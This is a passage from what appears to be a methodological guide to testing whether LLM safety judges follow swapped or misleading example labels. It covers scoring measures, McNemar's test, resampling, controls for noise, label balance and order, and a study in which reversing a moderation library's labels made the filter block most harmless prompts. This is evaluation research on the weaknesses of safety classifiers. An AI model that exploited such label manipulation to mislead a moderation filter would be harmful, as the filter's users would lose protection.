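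movement towards UNSAFE in general = (S + U) / 2

*How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) proposes a related measure, the targeted persuasion score. In its simplest form, it is the probability of a chosen answer with the added text minus its probability without that text, so it ranges from −1 to 1. If SAFE is the chosen answer and the correctly labelled prompt is the baseline, the swap above scores 0.40 − 0.05 = 0.35. Log-odds give more weight to changes near certainty. If the probability of UNSAFE falls from 0.999 to 0.99, the score is only 0.009, but the log-odds fall by 2.3.

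Nguyen and colleagues tested the score on 500 questions about official languages, each preceded by a false statement. Some false statements had high scores even though the model's top answer did not match them.

The tester usually reads token probabilities from the first token of the answer, which works for YES-UNSAFE and NO-SAFE but not for two labels that begin with the same token. Token probabilities are also less useful for judges that reason before answering. The reasoning has often determined the verdict before the judge states it, so the probability may be close to 0 or 1 regardless of what the demonstrations contributed.

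### Du and colleagues' susceptibility score

The susceptibility measure that Alloula and colleagues used comes from *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* by Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024). Du and colleagues wanted to know how easily added text changes a model's answers about people and places, and whether it changes them less when the model already knows the subject well. They began with the persuasion score of a single context c, meaning a piece of text placed before the question q:

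ψ(c, q) = Σ p(a | c, q) × ln[p(a | c, q) / p(a | q)], summed over all answers a

Here p(a | c, q) is the probability of answer a after context c, and p(a | q) is its average probability across contexts. The score is zero if the context leaves every answer at its average probability. Susceptibility is the average persuasion score, with each context weighted by its probability:

χ(q) = Σ p(c) × ψ(c, q), summed over all contexts c

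This quantity is the mutual information between context and answer. It measures how much, on average, knowing which context the model received reduces uncertainty about the answer. Its unit is the nat, the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit. It ranges from 0, when the context makes no difference, to the total uncertainty about the answer, when the context completely determines it.

Applying the score to a label swap means treating the correct and swapped demonstrations as two equally likely contexts. If the probability of UNSAFE is again 0.95 with correct labels and 0.60 with swapped ones, the average is 0.775. The persuasion scores are then 0.118 for the correct set and 0.077 for the swapped set, and susceptibility is their average, about 0.097 nats. The maximum here is ln 2, or 0.693 nats.

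The score measures the size of a change but not its direction, so it would be the same if the swap had raised the probability from 0.60 to 0.95. Nguyen and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the original score, designed their own score partly to fix this.

Du and colleagues could not add up all possible contexts, so they sampled 600 for each type of question and used next-token probabilities as an approximation. They then checked whether contexts that changed a model's answer to match them had higher persuasion scores than those that did not. The difference was significant in 59% of cases for open questions, but in only 34% for yes-or-no questions, which are closer to safety verdicts. So even a tester who has all the probabilities should report flips alongside the persuasion score.

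Alloula and colleagues adapted the idea to judges that return only SAFE or UNSAFE. They replaced the change in probabilities with the flip rate and averaged it over four conditions: helpful context, irrelevant context, correct demonstrations and misleading demonstrations. They compared each condition with the base prompt, which had no added context or demonstrations.

Du and colleagues' score is proportional to the flip rate if a judge always gives the same verdict to the same prompt and two prompts are equally likely. An item then scores 0.693 if its verdict flips and 0 if it doesn't, so the average over all items is 0.693 times the flip rate. For a single pair of prompts, both measures would rank such judges in the same order.

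Averaging over four conditions loses more information. A judge with flip rates of 20%, 0%, 2% and 2% has a susceptibility of 6%, the same as a judge with a flip rate of 6% in every condition. Yet the first judge is strongly affected by helpful context and barely affected by demonstrations. The separate rates are therefore more useful than their average for a label-swap test.

### McNemar's test

Suppose that swapping the labels flips ten verdicts, and that nine go from right to wrong and one from wrong to right. McNemar's test measures how surprising that split would be if the swap had no effect on accuracy. Each flip would then be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 9 to 1, in either direction, is

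p = 2 × (1 + 10) / 2¹⁰ = 22/1,024 ≈ 0.02

The 1 and the 10 are the numbers of ways to get no heads and one head in ten tosses. Items whose verdict did not change do not enter the calculation, so the p-value is the same for 200 test items as for 2,000. The tester should also report the drop in accuracy, which is 4 points with 200 items but 0.4 points with 2,000.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) and *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* both use the exact McNemar test. But Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) advise against it in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* because it misses too many real differences. They calculated how often several versions of the test give a false alarm in 9,595 scenarios with no real difference. At the usual 5% threshold, the exact test gave a false alarm only 2.0% of the time on average.

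They recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value. Its false-positive rate averaged 3.5% and never exceeded 5%. For a split of 7 to 1, it lowers p from 0.070 to 0.039, which makes the result significant at the 5% level. A split of 9 to 1 is significant either way, with p falling from 0.021 to 0.012.

To detect whether a judge follows swapped labels, McNemar's test is best applied to whether the verdicts are correct, rather than to the verdicts themselves. Suppose a judge that follows the swapped labels flips ten verdicts, five on unsafe items and five on safe ones. All ten go from right to wrong, so p is 0.002 for correctness. But five go from UNSAFE to SAFE and five from SAFE to UNSAFE, so p is 1 for the verdicts. The two p-values would be reversed if the judge had simply become stricter and changed ten verdicts from SAFE to UNSAFE,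 again on five items of each kind.

In the 200-item example, the flips split 12 to 12 on both counts, so McNemar's test gives p = 1 even though 24 verdicts changed. The test checks only whether flips favour one direction, so it cannot show whether there were more flips than usual.

*Judging the Judges* (2026), which compared prompts for the same judge on 400 items, estimates that the test needs 40 to 50 flips for an 80% chance of a significant result. That is about right if 70% of the flips go one way. To get 47 flips, a tester would need about 400 items at a flip rate of 12%, or nearly 1,600 at a rate of 3%. On the 194 items of NovelPrompts, almost a quarter of all verdicts would have to flip.

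Testing many judges creates the opposite problem. With 13 judges, independent tests and a threshold of 5%, the chance of at least one false alarm is up to 49%. Holm's correction, which *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* applied to its 18 tests, compares the smallest p-value with the threshold divided by the number of tests. For 13 judges, this cutoff is 0.0038, so a split of 9 to 1 would no longer be significant, but a split of 10 to 0 still would be.

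### Uncertainty over items and example draws

McNemar's test treats the demonstrations as fixed. If one set of four gives a p-value of 0.02, the tester has evidence about that set, and one of its examples may be unusually misleading. This evidence is enough for a developer who only wants to check the prompt in use. A claim about how the judge responds to swapped labels in general requires testing several sets of demonstrations.

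Verdicts from different draws should not be pooled as if they were independent. With 200 items and 20 draws, each using a different set of demonstrations, there are 4,000 pairs of verdicts, but a difficult item may flip in most draws, and an odd set may flip many items at once. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors for related questions, which allow for such dependence. According to *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for comparing evaluations, these can be more than three times as large as the standard errors that researchers usually report.

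Resampling handles both sources of uncertainty. The tester makes a table with a row for each item and a column for each draw. Each cell contains the change in correctness between correct and swapped labels: −1 if the verdict went from right to wrong, 1 if it went from wrong to right, and 0 otherwise. With repeated runs, the cell holds their average. Then the tester:

1. draws as many rows as the table has, at random and with replacement, so that some items appear twice and others not at all;
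2. does the same with the columns;
3. averages the cells where the chosen rows and columns meet;
4. repeats all this several thousand times and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

Resampling keeps or drops each item as a whole. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) likewise resamples each question together with all its paraphrases.

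Ignoring the variation between draws can make a result look far more certain than it is. Suppose that swapping the labels lowers accuracy by 4 points on average, but the effect varies between draws with a standard deviation of 6 points. With a single draw, the standard error from that variation is 6 points, whether there are 200 test items or 20,000. It falls to 2.7 points with five draws and 1.3 with 20. Of these three, only the 20-draw test clearly distinguishes the 4-point fall from zero, and this calculation still leaves out the uncertainty over items.

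Drawing more demonstration sets helps less if the pool is small, because the sets then share many demonstrations. Resampling is also unreliable with only a few draws, because they cannot represent the range of possible sets. Alloula and colleagues report standard deviations over five seeds but do not say whether each seed used new demonstrations. If the demonstrations stayed the same, those standard deviations reflect only the variation between runs.

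Regression is an alternative to resampling. *Judging the Judges* fitted a mixed-effects model, which estimates the effect of each prompt while allowing some items to be harder than others, and the results closely matched those of McNemar's test. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) used a logistic version to separate the effect of the prompt from the effects of the judge and the type of test. For a label swap, the model should also let the effect of swapping vary between draws, because otherwise it would have the same flaw as pooling.

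If the result is not significant, the labels may still have had an effect. Before running the test, the tester should decide how large a change would matter, say 3 points of accuracy. If the 95% range runs from −1 to 1, the swap made no important difference on average. If it runs from −9 to 7, the judge may have ignored the labels or followed them on many items, and the tester needs more items, more draws or both.

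## Which controls show that the labels caused the change?

A judge's verdicts can change between correct and swapped demonstrations even if the judge ignores which label belongs to which text. Some verdicts vary from run to run, and some judges favour the last label in the prompt, which a swap always changes. A tester can rule out such explanations by running extra versions of the prompt as controls. The most important controls are for noise, label balance and order, because each of these can change many verdicts on its own.

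### Repeated runs of the same prompt

In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested five judges that read a record of an AI agent's actions and decide whether the agent kept to a safety policy. They ran each prompt three times at temperature 0 and measured the repeat-run floor, which is the percentage of pairs of identical runs that gave different verdicts. The floor was 0.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 6.8% for GPT-5.4-mini. Using six runs instead of three changed the floors by at most 0.4 percentage points.

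Weng and colleagues then reworded the policy without changing its meaning and subtracted each judge's floor from its flip rate. The rewordings flipped about 8% of GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts on average, but only 1.1 points of that were above its floor, a difference that was not statistically significant. Claude Haiku 4.5 flipped only about 4% of its verdicts, but 3.6 points of that were above its floor, so rewording clearly affected it even though it changed fewer verdicts.

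Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance*, define the floor differently. They tested whether the tone of a reply affects safety verdicts, and scored each unmodified reply three times. Their floor is the share of replies whose three verdicts were not all the same. With two possible verdicts, any split is two to one, so two of the three pairs of verdicts disagree. Their floor is therefore 1.5 times what Weng and colleagues would calculate from the same runs.

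How the floor is counted can matter when a result is close. DeepSeek-Chat had a floor of 4.8% and no flip rate above 3.5%, so Zhou and colleagues drew no conclusion about how tone affects it. If the floor were counted by pairs of runs, it would be 3.2%, slightly below the highest flip rate. A label-swap test should use the pairwise floor, because a flip rate also compares two runs. Zhou and colleagues were still right to be cautious, since they count an effect only if the flip rate's whole confidence interval lies above the floor.

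The tester should repeat the swapped prompt as well as the correct one. Suppose that a judge labels an item UNSAFE with probability q under correct labels and r under swapped labels, and that runs are independent. Then, for that item:

flip rate between the two prompts = q(1 − r) + r(1 − q)

average of the two floors = q(1 − q) + r(1 − r)

flip rate − average floor = (q − r)²

The subtraction leaves the squared change in the probability of UNSAFE. Its average over all items is zero only if no item's probability changed.

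Using just one floor can hide a real effect. If q is 0.5 and r is 0.9, the flip rate and the floor under correct labels are both 50%, so the swap seems to have no effect. But the floor under swapped labels is only 18%, which makes the average floor 34%. Subtracting that average from the flip rate leaves 16%, which equals (r − q)², or 0.4 squared. Floors can differ substantially in practice. In Zhou and colleagues' study, GPT-4o-mini gave inconsistent verdicts on 0.5% of the unmodified replies but on 10.0% of the same replies after one of the modifications.

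The floor also has to match the way the tester reaches a verdict. If each verdict is the majority of five runs, the floor is the flip rate between two such majorities, which is usually lower than the flip rate between single runs.

### Swapping an unbalanced set

Swapping the labels of a 3:1 set makes it 1:3, which also changes the more common label. This alone could change the verdicts through majority-label bias, the tendency to give whichever label is most common among the demonstrations. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues identified this bias in GPT-3 when they asked it to sort film reviews into positive and negative (*Calibrate Before Use*, 2021).

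*Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026) shows how large the effect can be in a judge. The experiment used Llama 3.1 8B to judge another model's answers to questions about videos. The other model watched the videos, but the judge saw only text. It compared each answer with a reference answer and replied "Yes" to accept it or "No" to reject it. The judge's prompt contained four worked examples with verdicts.

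Ahmad and colleagues varied how many of the examples had a "Yes" verdict but kept the same answers to be judged. They used 200 answers from each of two public sets of video questions, NExT-QA and MSVD-QA. Two people marked every answer, and a language model settled their disagreements.

| Verdicts in the four examples | Accepted, NExT-QA | Wrongly accepted / wrongly rejected, NExT-QA | Accepted, MSVD-QA |
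|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Yes, 3 No | 58.0% | 33 / 30 | 64.0% |
| 2 Yes, 2 No (one set) | 55.5% | 40 / 42 | 61.5% |
| 2 Yes, 2 No (another set) | 55.0% | 33 / 36 | 66.0% |
| 3 Yes, 1 No | 86.0% | 66 / 7 | 83.0% |
| Human verdicts | 56.5% | | 63.5% |

The acceptance rate on NExT-QA was 28 points higher with three "Yes" examples than with one, even though no labels were swapped. Swapping the labels of a 3:1 set changes the balance in the same way, so a tester could easily attribute a difference of this size to the labels being wrong.

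Only the set with mostly "Yes" examples moved the judge far from the human verdicts. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that this judge already leaned towards "Yes", so extra "Yes" examples changed many borderline verdicts to "Yes", while extra "No" examples had to overcome the lean. They did not record the token probabilities that could confirm this. If they are right, swapping a 3:1 set could have a different effect from swapping a 1:3 set, and which effect is larger would depend on the judge's initial lean.

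The experiment is limited as evidence about safety judges because it tested only one judge, on a task that wasn't about safety. It also used only one set of examples for each unbalanced ratio, so a peculiarity of that set could have caused the result. The set with mostly "Yes" verdicts also had a different mix of question types, with two examples about the timing of events and one about causes, while the other sets had one about timing and two about causes.

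Ahmad and colleagues argue that the mix of question types in the examples cannot explain a jump of 20 to 30 points, because average scores differed by only about 9 points between question types. But that figure describes the questions the judge was assessing, not the ones in its examples, so the mix could still explain the jump. Their one-example prompts offer better support. Acceptance rates on NExT-QA averaged 5.08 points higher with the two sets that had a "Yes" example than with the two that had a "No" example. This effect is in the same direction as the larger jump, but it is much smaller and based on only two sets of each kind.

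A tester can avoid the problem by using sets with equal numbers of SAFE and UNSAFE labels. If the deployed prompt has three SAFE labels and one UNSAFE label, the tester can reverse the UNSAFE label and one of the SAFE labels, which makes two labels wrong but keeps the 3:1 balance. The tester can also compare the fully swapped set with different, correctly labelled demonstrations that have one SAFE label and three UNSAFE labels.

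### Swapping always changes the last label

Even in a balanced set, swapping the labels changes their order, which can affect the verdict. If the last demonstration was labelled UNSAFE, it is now labelled SAFE, and language models often have a recency bias, a tendency to repeat labels near the end of the prompt. When Zhao and colleagues gave a 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 three positive reviews followed by one negative review, it answered "Negative" nearly 90% of the time. With one review of each kind, reversing their order lowered the model's accuracy from 88.5% to 51.3%, although both labels were correct.

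Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, tried all 24 orders of four film reviews, two positive and two negative. Some orders gave accuracy above 85% and others about 50%. Most of the bad orders made the model give one label far too often, which a bias towards the last label would also do.

But recency cannot be the whole explanation, because no sequence of labels worked well across all models. One order gave 88.7% accuracy with GPT-2 XL and 51.6% with the next smaller GPT-2. A tester therefore can't assume that an order that worked for one judge is harmless for another.

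These models are old, and the effect is smaller in newer ones. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models, including GPT-5-nano, on tasks such as sorting news by topic and solving maths problems. They drew ten sets of demonstrations and tried each in ten orders, so they could measure the effect of order separately from the effect of the choice of examples. On average, accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.0 points when only the order changed and 2.3 points when only the set changed. For GPT-5-nano, order mattered slightly more than the choice of examples. None of the tasks was safety judging, but a spread of 2 points is large enough to hide a small effect of swapped labels or be mistaken for one.

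The remedy is to counterbalance the order. For the game-forum example, two orders and two labellings give four prompts:

| Prompt | First demonstration | Last demonstration | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Complaint: SAFE | Cheat: UNSAFE | Correct |
| B | Complaint: UNSAFE | Cheat: SAFE | Swapped |
| C | Cheat: UNSAFE | Complaint: SAFE | Correct |
| D | Cheat: SAFE | Complaint: UNSAFE | Swapped |

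A judge might ignore which label belongs to which text, but call 60% of items UNSAFE when the last label is UNSAFE and 40% when it is SAFE. A tester who runs only A and B would see the share of UNSAFE verdicts fall by 20 points after the swap. Between C and D, the share would rise by 20 points. Averaged over both pairs, the share is 50% with both correct and swapped labels, so counterbalancing shows that the swap did not make the judge stricter or more lenient.

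Averaging does not correct the flip rate, though, because flips in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling. At least 20% of this judge's verdicts flip between A and B, and at least 20% between C and D. The tester should therefore also compare A with D and B with C. Within each of these pairs the same labels appear in the same positions, so this judge's verdicts would differ only through noise.

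The texts change places between A and D, and between B and C. Any swap has to move either the labels or the texts, so the tester needs all four prompts rather than a single comparison. With four demonstrations, the tester can use the same method, running each set in one order and then again with the positions of the safe and unsafe texts swapped.

With this control, the test takes 32,000 calls (200 test items × 20 example draws × two orders × two labellings × two runs of each prompt). The earlier plan, with one order and five runs, took 41,000. Two runs are enough for a repeat-run floor if the tester averages it over this many prompts.

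### How much one example draw can mislead

Balance and order do not account for all the differences between sets of demonstrations. When Ahmad and colleagues ran their pipeline with a single example in the prompt, measured accuracy on the NExT-QA test set varied by 18.14 points over five draws, from 53.06% to 71.20%. Accuracy here means the share of answers that the judge accepted, so the judge appeared that much more lenient with some examples than with others.

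Accuracy was 55.11% without any examples. Someone who had tried only the most favourable of the five draws would have reported that adding an example raised accuracy by 16.09 points. The average gain over all five was 5.88 points, which was not statistically significant.

The judge may not account for the whole spread, because the model that wrote the answers also received the examples. The example's label explains only part of the spread, since results differed by 5.68 points between the two "No" examples and by 5.16 points between the two "Yes" examples. With four examples, and without the set that had mostly "Yes" verdicts, the range shrank to 4.24 points.

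This variation affects a label-swap test less, because the test compares each set of demonstrations with itself, but the effect of the swap can still vary between sets.

### Can calibration remove the bias?

Zhao and colleagues proposed a correction called contextual calibration. The tester replaces the item with a content-free input, such as "N/A", and records the probability the model gives each label. The probabilities should be equal, but GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8% in one of their prompts, which had one positive and one negative review as examples. The correction divides each label's probability for a real item by its probability for "N/A" and chooses the label with the larger result.

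Suppose that a judge gives UNSAFE a probability of 0.618 and SAFE 0.382 when "N/A" replaces the post, and gives them 0.60 and 0.40 for a new post. The uncorrected verdict is UNSAFE, but the probability of UNSAFE is lower for this post than for "N/A". Dividing each probability by its "N/A" value gives 0.97 for UNSAFE and 1.05 for SAFE, so the corrected verdict is SAFE.

With two labels, the correction amounts to subtracting the log-odds for "N/A" from every item's log-odds. This removes a general shift towards UNSAFE, whether it comes from label balance or from the last label. It doesn't affect the movement towards the reversed mapping, (S − U)/2, because it subtracts the same amount from both average shifts, S and U. So a tester who already calculates that measure doesn't need calibration to detect reversal, provided that the bias shifts all items by about the same amount, which Zhao and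 colleagues report is typical.

Calibration raised GPT-3's average accuracy by up to 30 points, but Lu and colleagues found that accuracy still varied widely between orders of the examples after calibration. *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023), a survey, adds that the method works less well on tasks with several sentences when the estimate of the bias is inaccurate. It also describes a later version that replaces "N/A" with random words from the task's own texts.

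Calibrating a safety judge with "N/A" is also difficult because "N/A" is harmless, so SAFE is the correct verdict under almost any policy. Forcing the judge to treat both labels as equally likely for "N/A" could make it too strict on real items. Random words from the test items might be more neutral, but some could be harmful. Ahmad and colleagues recommend calibration for judges but did not test it, and it is impossible if the provider reveals only the verdict. Balanced example sets and counterbalanced orders are therefore safer.

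### Reversed labels or any disturbance?

Swapping the labels might also change verdicts because contradictory or odd examples disrupt the judge's performance, rather than because the judge learns the reversed mapping. Testing this requires demonstrations whose labels are missing, partly wrong or attached to unrelated texts.

Demonstrations without labels show what the extra text does by itself. A tester needs this control when comparing correct or swapped labels with a prompt that has no demonstrations, as Alloula and colleagues did. Comparing correct labels with swapped ones doesn't require it, because the text is the same in both. Deleting the labels also removes the example of the answer format, so the instructions have to state the format clearly.

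With random labels, the tester can distinguish the effect of disordered labels from that of reversed ones, but when there are few demonstrations, random labels often upset the balance between SAFE and UNSAFE. Drawing four labels at random gives 16 equally likely results, and only six of them contain two SAFE and two UNSAFE. If two of the texts are safe and two unsafe, one of these six labels every text correctly, one labels every text wrongly, and four label two texts correctly and two wrongly. The tester can use those four in place of fully random labels.

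If the judge learns the mapping, a set with half its labels correct should lower accuracy about half as much as the full swap, as in the earlier calculation for random labels. If accuracy falls only because the labels contradict each other, the half-correct set may lower it as much as the full swap or more, because the fully swapped labels are consistent.

Adding unrelated examples tests whether extra text distracts the judge. Alloula and colleagues ran a similar control by shuffling their added explanations of slang and current events, so that each request came with an explanation written for another request. This caused no notable drop in performance, but the result may not hold for other judges or other kinds of irrelevant text. When Weng and colleagues added version numbers and review notes to a policy, 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts flipped, mostly from SAFE to UNSAFE. These figures include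 noise, and the judge with the highest flip rate, GPT-5.4-mini, also had the noise floor of 6.8%.

For a label-swap test, the unrelated examples could be four neutral sentences about the weather, two labelled SAFE and two labelled UNSAFE. Swapping these labels gives the judge no information about harm. If its verdicts still change by more than the floor, the positions of the labels are probably causing the change, and they may also be causing the change seen with the real demonstrations.

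### The wording of the prompt

The instructions are the same before and after a swap, so their wording cannot explain a difference in verdicts between the two versions. But the result may hold only for that wording. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote 12 judge prompts with the same definition of harm and used them with Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge six models' replies to 400 harmful requests. The share of DeepSeek V3's replies judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, depending on the prompt. Even among prompts with the same structure and the same kind of introduction, rewording changed the share by up to 20.1 percentage points.

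Zhang did not measure run-to-run noise, but random flips in a few percent of verdicts would be unlikely to shift the total by 20 points, since flips in opposite directions largely cancel. The study also had no human labels, so it cannot show which prompt is best. Nobody independently checked that the 12 prompts meant the same thing.

Weng and colleagues did check this, by requiring three annotators to agree that each rewritten policy kept the original's scope, its exceptions and four other features. Even these rewrites flipped up to 9.1% of a judge's verdicts above its floor. Which judges were most affected also depended on the policy. GPT-5.4-mini was the least affected of the four smaller judges under one policy and the most affected under another.

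A tester should repeat the label swap with two or three wordings of the instructions and calculate its effect separately for each. If swapping every label changes fewer verdicts than rewording the policy without changing its meaning, wrong labels are not the developer's main problem.

In Zhang's study, rewording the prompt changed the share of harmful verdicts by 39.6 points for copyright requests but did not change it for harassment, where the judge found no harmful replies under any prompt. A test with only clear-cut items could likewise miss an effect of swapped labels.

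### Neutral label names and tests that should change the verdict

The word "unsafe" has a meaning apart from the demonstrations, so a judge may not follow swapped labels because it would have to call a harmful post "safe". The tester can check this by replacing the labels with 1 and 2, as Alloula and colleagues did when they changed the written policy. If the instructions define 1 as "violates the policy", swapped demonstrations still contradict the instructions. If the instructions leave both numbers undefined, only the demonstrations give them meaning, so a judge that follows the swapped labels has made no mistake.

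If a judge follows the demonstrations when the labels are undefined numbers but not when they are SAFE and UNSAFE, it can learn a mapping from that many examples. Its resistance to swapped SAFE and UNSAFE labels must therefore come from the label words or the policy. If it follows the demonstrations in neither case, there may have been too few to learn from.

However, a model may still be more likely to choose one neutral name than another. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-3 tended to choose labels that are common in its training text, and chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist" on a dataset with equal numbers of each. The tester should therefore have 1 mean unsafe in half of the prompts and safe in the other half.

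This control is especially useful when the ordinary swap has no effect, because a broken test, such as a script that fails to insert the demonstrations, can produce the same result. Changing the policy also checks whether the judge can respond to its prompt. When Weng and colleagues replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, 32% to 71% of verdicts flipped, and all but one of the 516 flips went from UNSAFE to SAFE. But a judge that responds to a policy may ignore its demonstrations, so the tester should still run the version with undefined numbers.

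### Minimum controls

Every label-swap test needs the controls for noise, balance, order and example draw. The others depend on what the tester wants to claim.

| Rival explanation | Minimum control | When it is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts vary between runs | Run the correct and swapped prompts at least twice each and subtract the average floor | Always |
| The more common label changed | Use equal numbers of safe and unsafe demonstrations | Always |
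| The last label changed | Run each set in two orders, with safe and unsafe texts changing places | Always |
| One set of examples is unusual | Repeat the swap with several example draws | Always, unless the claim concerns one deployed prompt |
| Extra text changed the verdicts | Show the same texts without labels | When comparing with a prompt that has no demonstrations |
| Contradictory labels confused the judge | Make half the labels wrong and keep the balance | When claiming that the judge learned the reversed mapping |
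| Irrelevant or odd examples distracted the judge | Use neutral, unrelated texts and swap their labels | When claiming that the judge learned the reversed mapping |
| The result depends on the wording | Repeat the swap with two or three equivalent instructions | When generalising beyond one prompt |
| The word "unsafe" blocked the effect | Use 1 and 2 as labels, with each number standing for unsafe in half of the prompts | When the swap has little or no effect |

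## What do studies of examples in content moderation show?

Swapping labels had little effect on most of Alloula and colleagues' 13 judges, but it can strongly affect a moderation model built to rely on examples. In *Class-RAG*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2024) reversed the labels of the examples given to such a model. Its verdict changed from SAFE to UNSAFE on 99.49% of the safe items, but from UNSAFE to SAFE on only 12.29% of the unsafe ones.

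### How Class-RAG uses examples

Class-RAG, a system from Meta, screens prompts for image generators using a library of 7,050 labelled prompts, about half of them safe. For each new prompt, it retrieves the two most similar safe prompts and the two most similar unsafe ones, and gives all four to the judge. Each example comes with its label and a short explanation written by a larger model, Llama 3 70B. Developers can change the system's behaviour within minutes or hours by adding an example to the library, while retraining a model usually takes days or weeks.

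The judge is Llama 3 8B, which Chen and colleagues fine-tuned on 61,128 prompts, each with its four retrieved examples. They trained it to give its verdict, then name the example that supports the verdict, then explain, but in use it stops after the verdict. Its instruction is to check the text "according to given reference examples" and includes no written policy.

One training item describes a surgeon's steady hand guiding a scalpel through tissue. Its correct answer is "unsafe", on the grounds that surgery might trigger self-harm, and the answer cites a retrieved example with almost the same wording. Another retrieved example also describes a surgeon with a scalpel but is labelled "safe". A model can easily get such items right by copying the label of the closest match.

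The training may have encouraged copying even more directly. Chen and colleagues built the library from 7,050 of the training prompts, about 12% of the total. Unless they excluded exact matches, which they do not mention doing, each of those prompts would have retrieved itself during training, along with the correct answer.

### What happened when the labels were reversed

For the test, Chen and colleagues reversed every label in the library, deleted the explanations and ran the same test items again:

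| True label | Items | SAFE verdicts, original library | SAFE verdicts, reversed library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 8,184 | 8,181 | 39 |
| Unsafe | 9,076 | 0 | 1,115 |

With the example labels reversed, the judge's accuracy fell from 99.98% to 46.4%, and 53.6% of all verdicts flipped. Noise is an unlikely explanation, because the judge made only three errors on 17,260 items with the original library. Label balance is not the cause either, since the judge saw two examples of each label both times. The order of the labels probably stayed the same too, because the prompt template lists the examples labelled unsafe first. Reversing the labels would therefore have changed the order of the texts.

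The missing explanations are a more serious problem. Chen and colleagues deleted them only from the reversed library, so the two conditions differ in more than the labels. The judge had learned from examples with explanations and may have become more likely to answer UNSAFE when they were missing.

A judge that answered UNSAFE to everything would have changed its verdict on nearly all of the safe items and none of the unsafe ones. The actual result was close to this, so 99.49% is weaker evidence of label-following than it looks. The 1,115 changes from UNSAFE to SAFE are better evidence, because a general shift towards UNSAFE cannot produce them. Running the original labels without explanations would have shown how many of the other changes were due to the labels.

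Chen and colleagues interpret the result as strong instruction-following. They attribute the difference between the two directions to Llama 3's safety training, which they think made the model memorise unsafe content. This explanation fits the idea that the prior is strongest for harmful material, but they did not test it, for instance by repeating the experiment with a model that had no safety training. Alternatively, the judge may answer UNSAFE whenever any close match has that label. After the reversal, every safe item had two close matches labelled unsafe, and every unsafe item still had two examples with that label, though their texts were harmless.

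If a script reversed all the labels in such a library, the filter would block nearly every harmless prompt but let through about one harmful prompt in eight. The result does not show what a single wrong label would do, because all four examples were wrong at once. The result does suggest that adding safe examples may not be enough to stop the system from blocking harmless content. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that Class-RAG struggles to follow safe examples and plan to work on this.

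### Training, similarity and the missing policy

Class-RAG differs from an ordinary prompted judge in at least three ways that could make it follow labels more closely: its training, the similarity of the examples to the item, and the lack of a written policy. No experiment has varied these one at a time, but some of Chen and colleagues' other results help assess them.

The baseline for Class-RAG was the same Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned on the same data but with a list of seven harm categories instead of examples. Both models scored 1.000 on the original test set by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which reaches 1 when a model ranks every unsafe item above every safe one. The texts alone were therefore enough to separate safe from unsafe, yet Class-RAG still changed its verdicts when the examples changed. Training is a plausible cause, since training a model with reliable examples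 does little to teach it to classify without them.

Similarity matters because the judge doesn't need to work out a general rule when a demonstration closely matches the message. Suppose the game-forum judge has to label "Go back to last month's version and the speed trick works", and one of its demonstrations is "The speed trick still works if you reinstall last month's version", labelled SAFE. The judge can copy the label. If the demonstration is instead about seeing through walls, the judge has to infer that the forum permits cheats in general to reach the same verdict, which contradicts the policy. The label-copying attention heads that Halawi and colleagues found in GPT-J would also favour the closer match.

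Chen and colleagues did not compare retrieved examples with random ones, but they did compare libraries. They tested Class-RAG on two further collections of image prompts, first with the original library and then with added examples from the same collections as the test items:

| Examples in the prompt | AUPRC on I2P++ | AUPRC on Unsafe Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.377 | 0.959 |
| Four, from the original library | 0.229 | 0.917 |
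| Four, from the expanded library | 0.791 | 0.985 |

With the original library, four examples with unaltered labels gave worse results than no examples on both collections. When closer matches were available, four examples more than doubled the score on I2P++. Going from four to eight examples helped much less, raising that score from 0.791 to 0.839.

The gain on I2P++ may overstate the value of similar examples, however. Its unsafe items are all image-generation prompts from one collection, and its safe items are all photo captions from another. The style of a retrieved caption therefore reveals the answer, regardless of the caption's content. The gain on Unsafe Diffusion is much smaller, though there was also less room for improvement.

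### Close examples without special training

If similarity alone were enough, general-purpose judges should also respond strongly to close examples. *SORRY-Bench* (2024), the set of unsafe requests and replies that Alloula and colleagues later used, provides a partial test. Its judges decide whether a reply fulfils a harmful request. The researchers gave each judge six other replies to the same request, with human labels, and measured agreement with human verdicts on 4,400 test replies by Cohen's kappa:

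| Judge | No examples | Six examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.789 | 0.796 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 0.715 | 0.743 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.534 | 0.607 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.539 | 0.136 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.390 | 0.006 |
| Gemma 7B Instruct | 0.544 | −0.545 |

These models are now several generations old, so the pattern is more informative than the scores themselves. GPT-4o hardly improved, although it had room to. Human annotators agreed with one another at an average of 0.905, and GPT-3.5 Turbo reached 0.838 after the researchers fine-tuned it on the same labels they used as examples. The labels therefore contained useful information that GPT-4o did not learn from six close examples.

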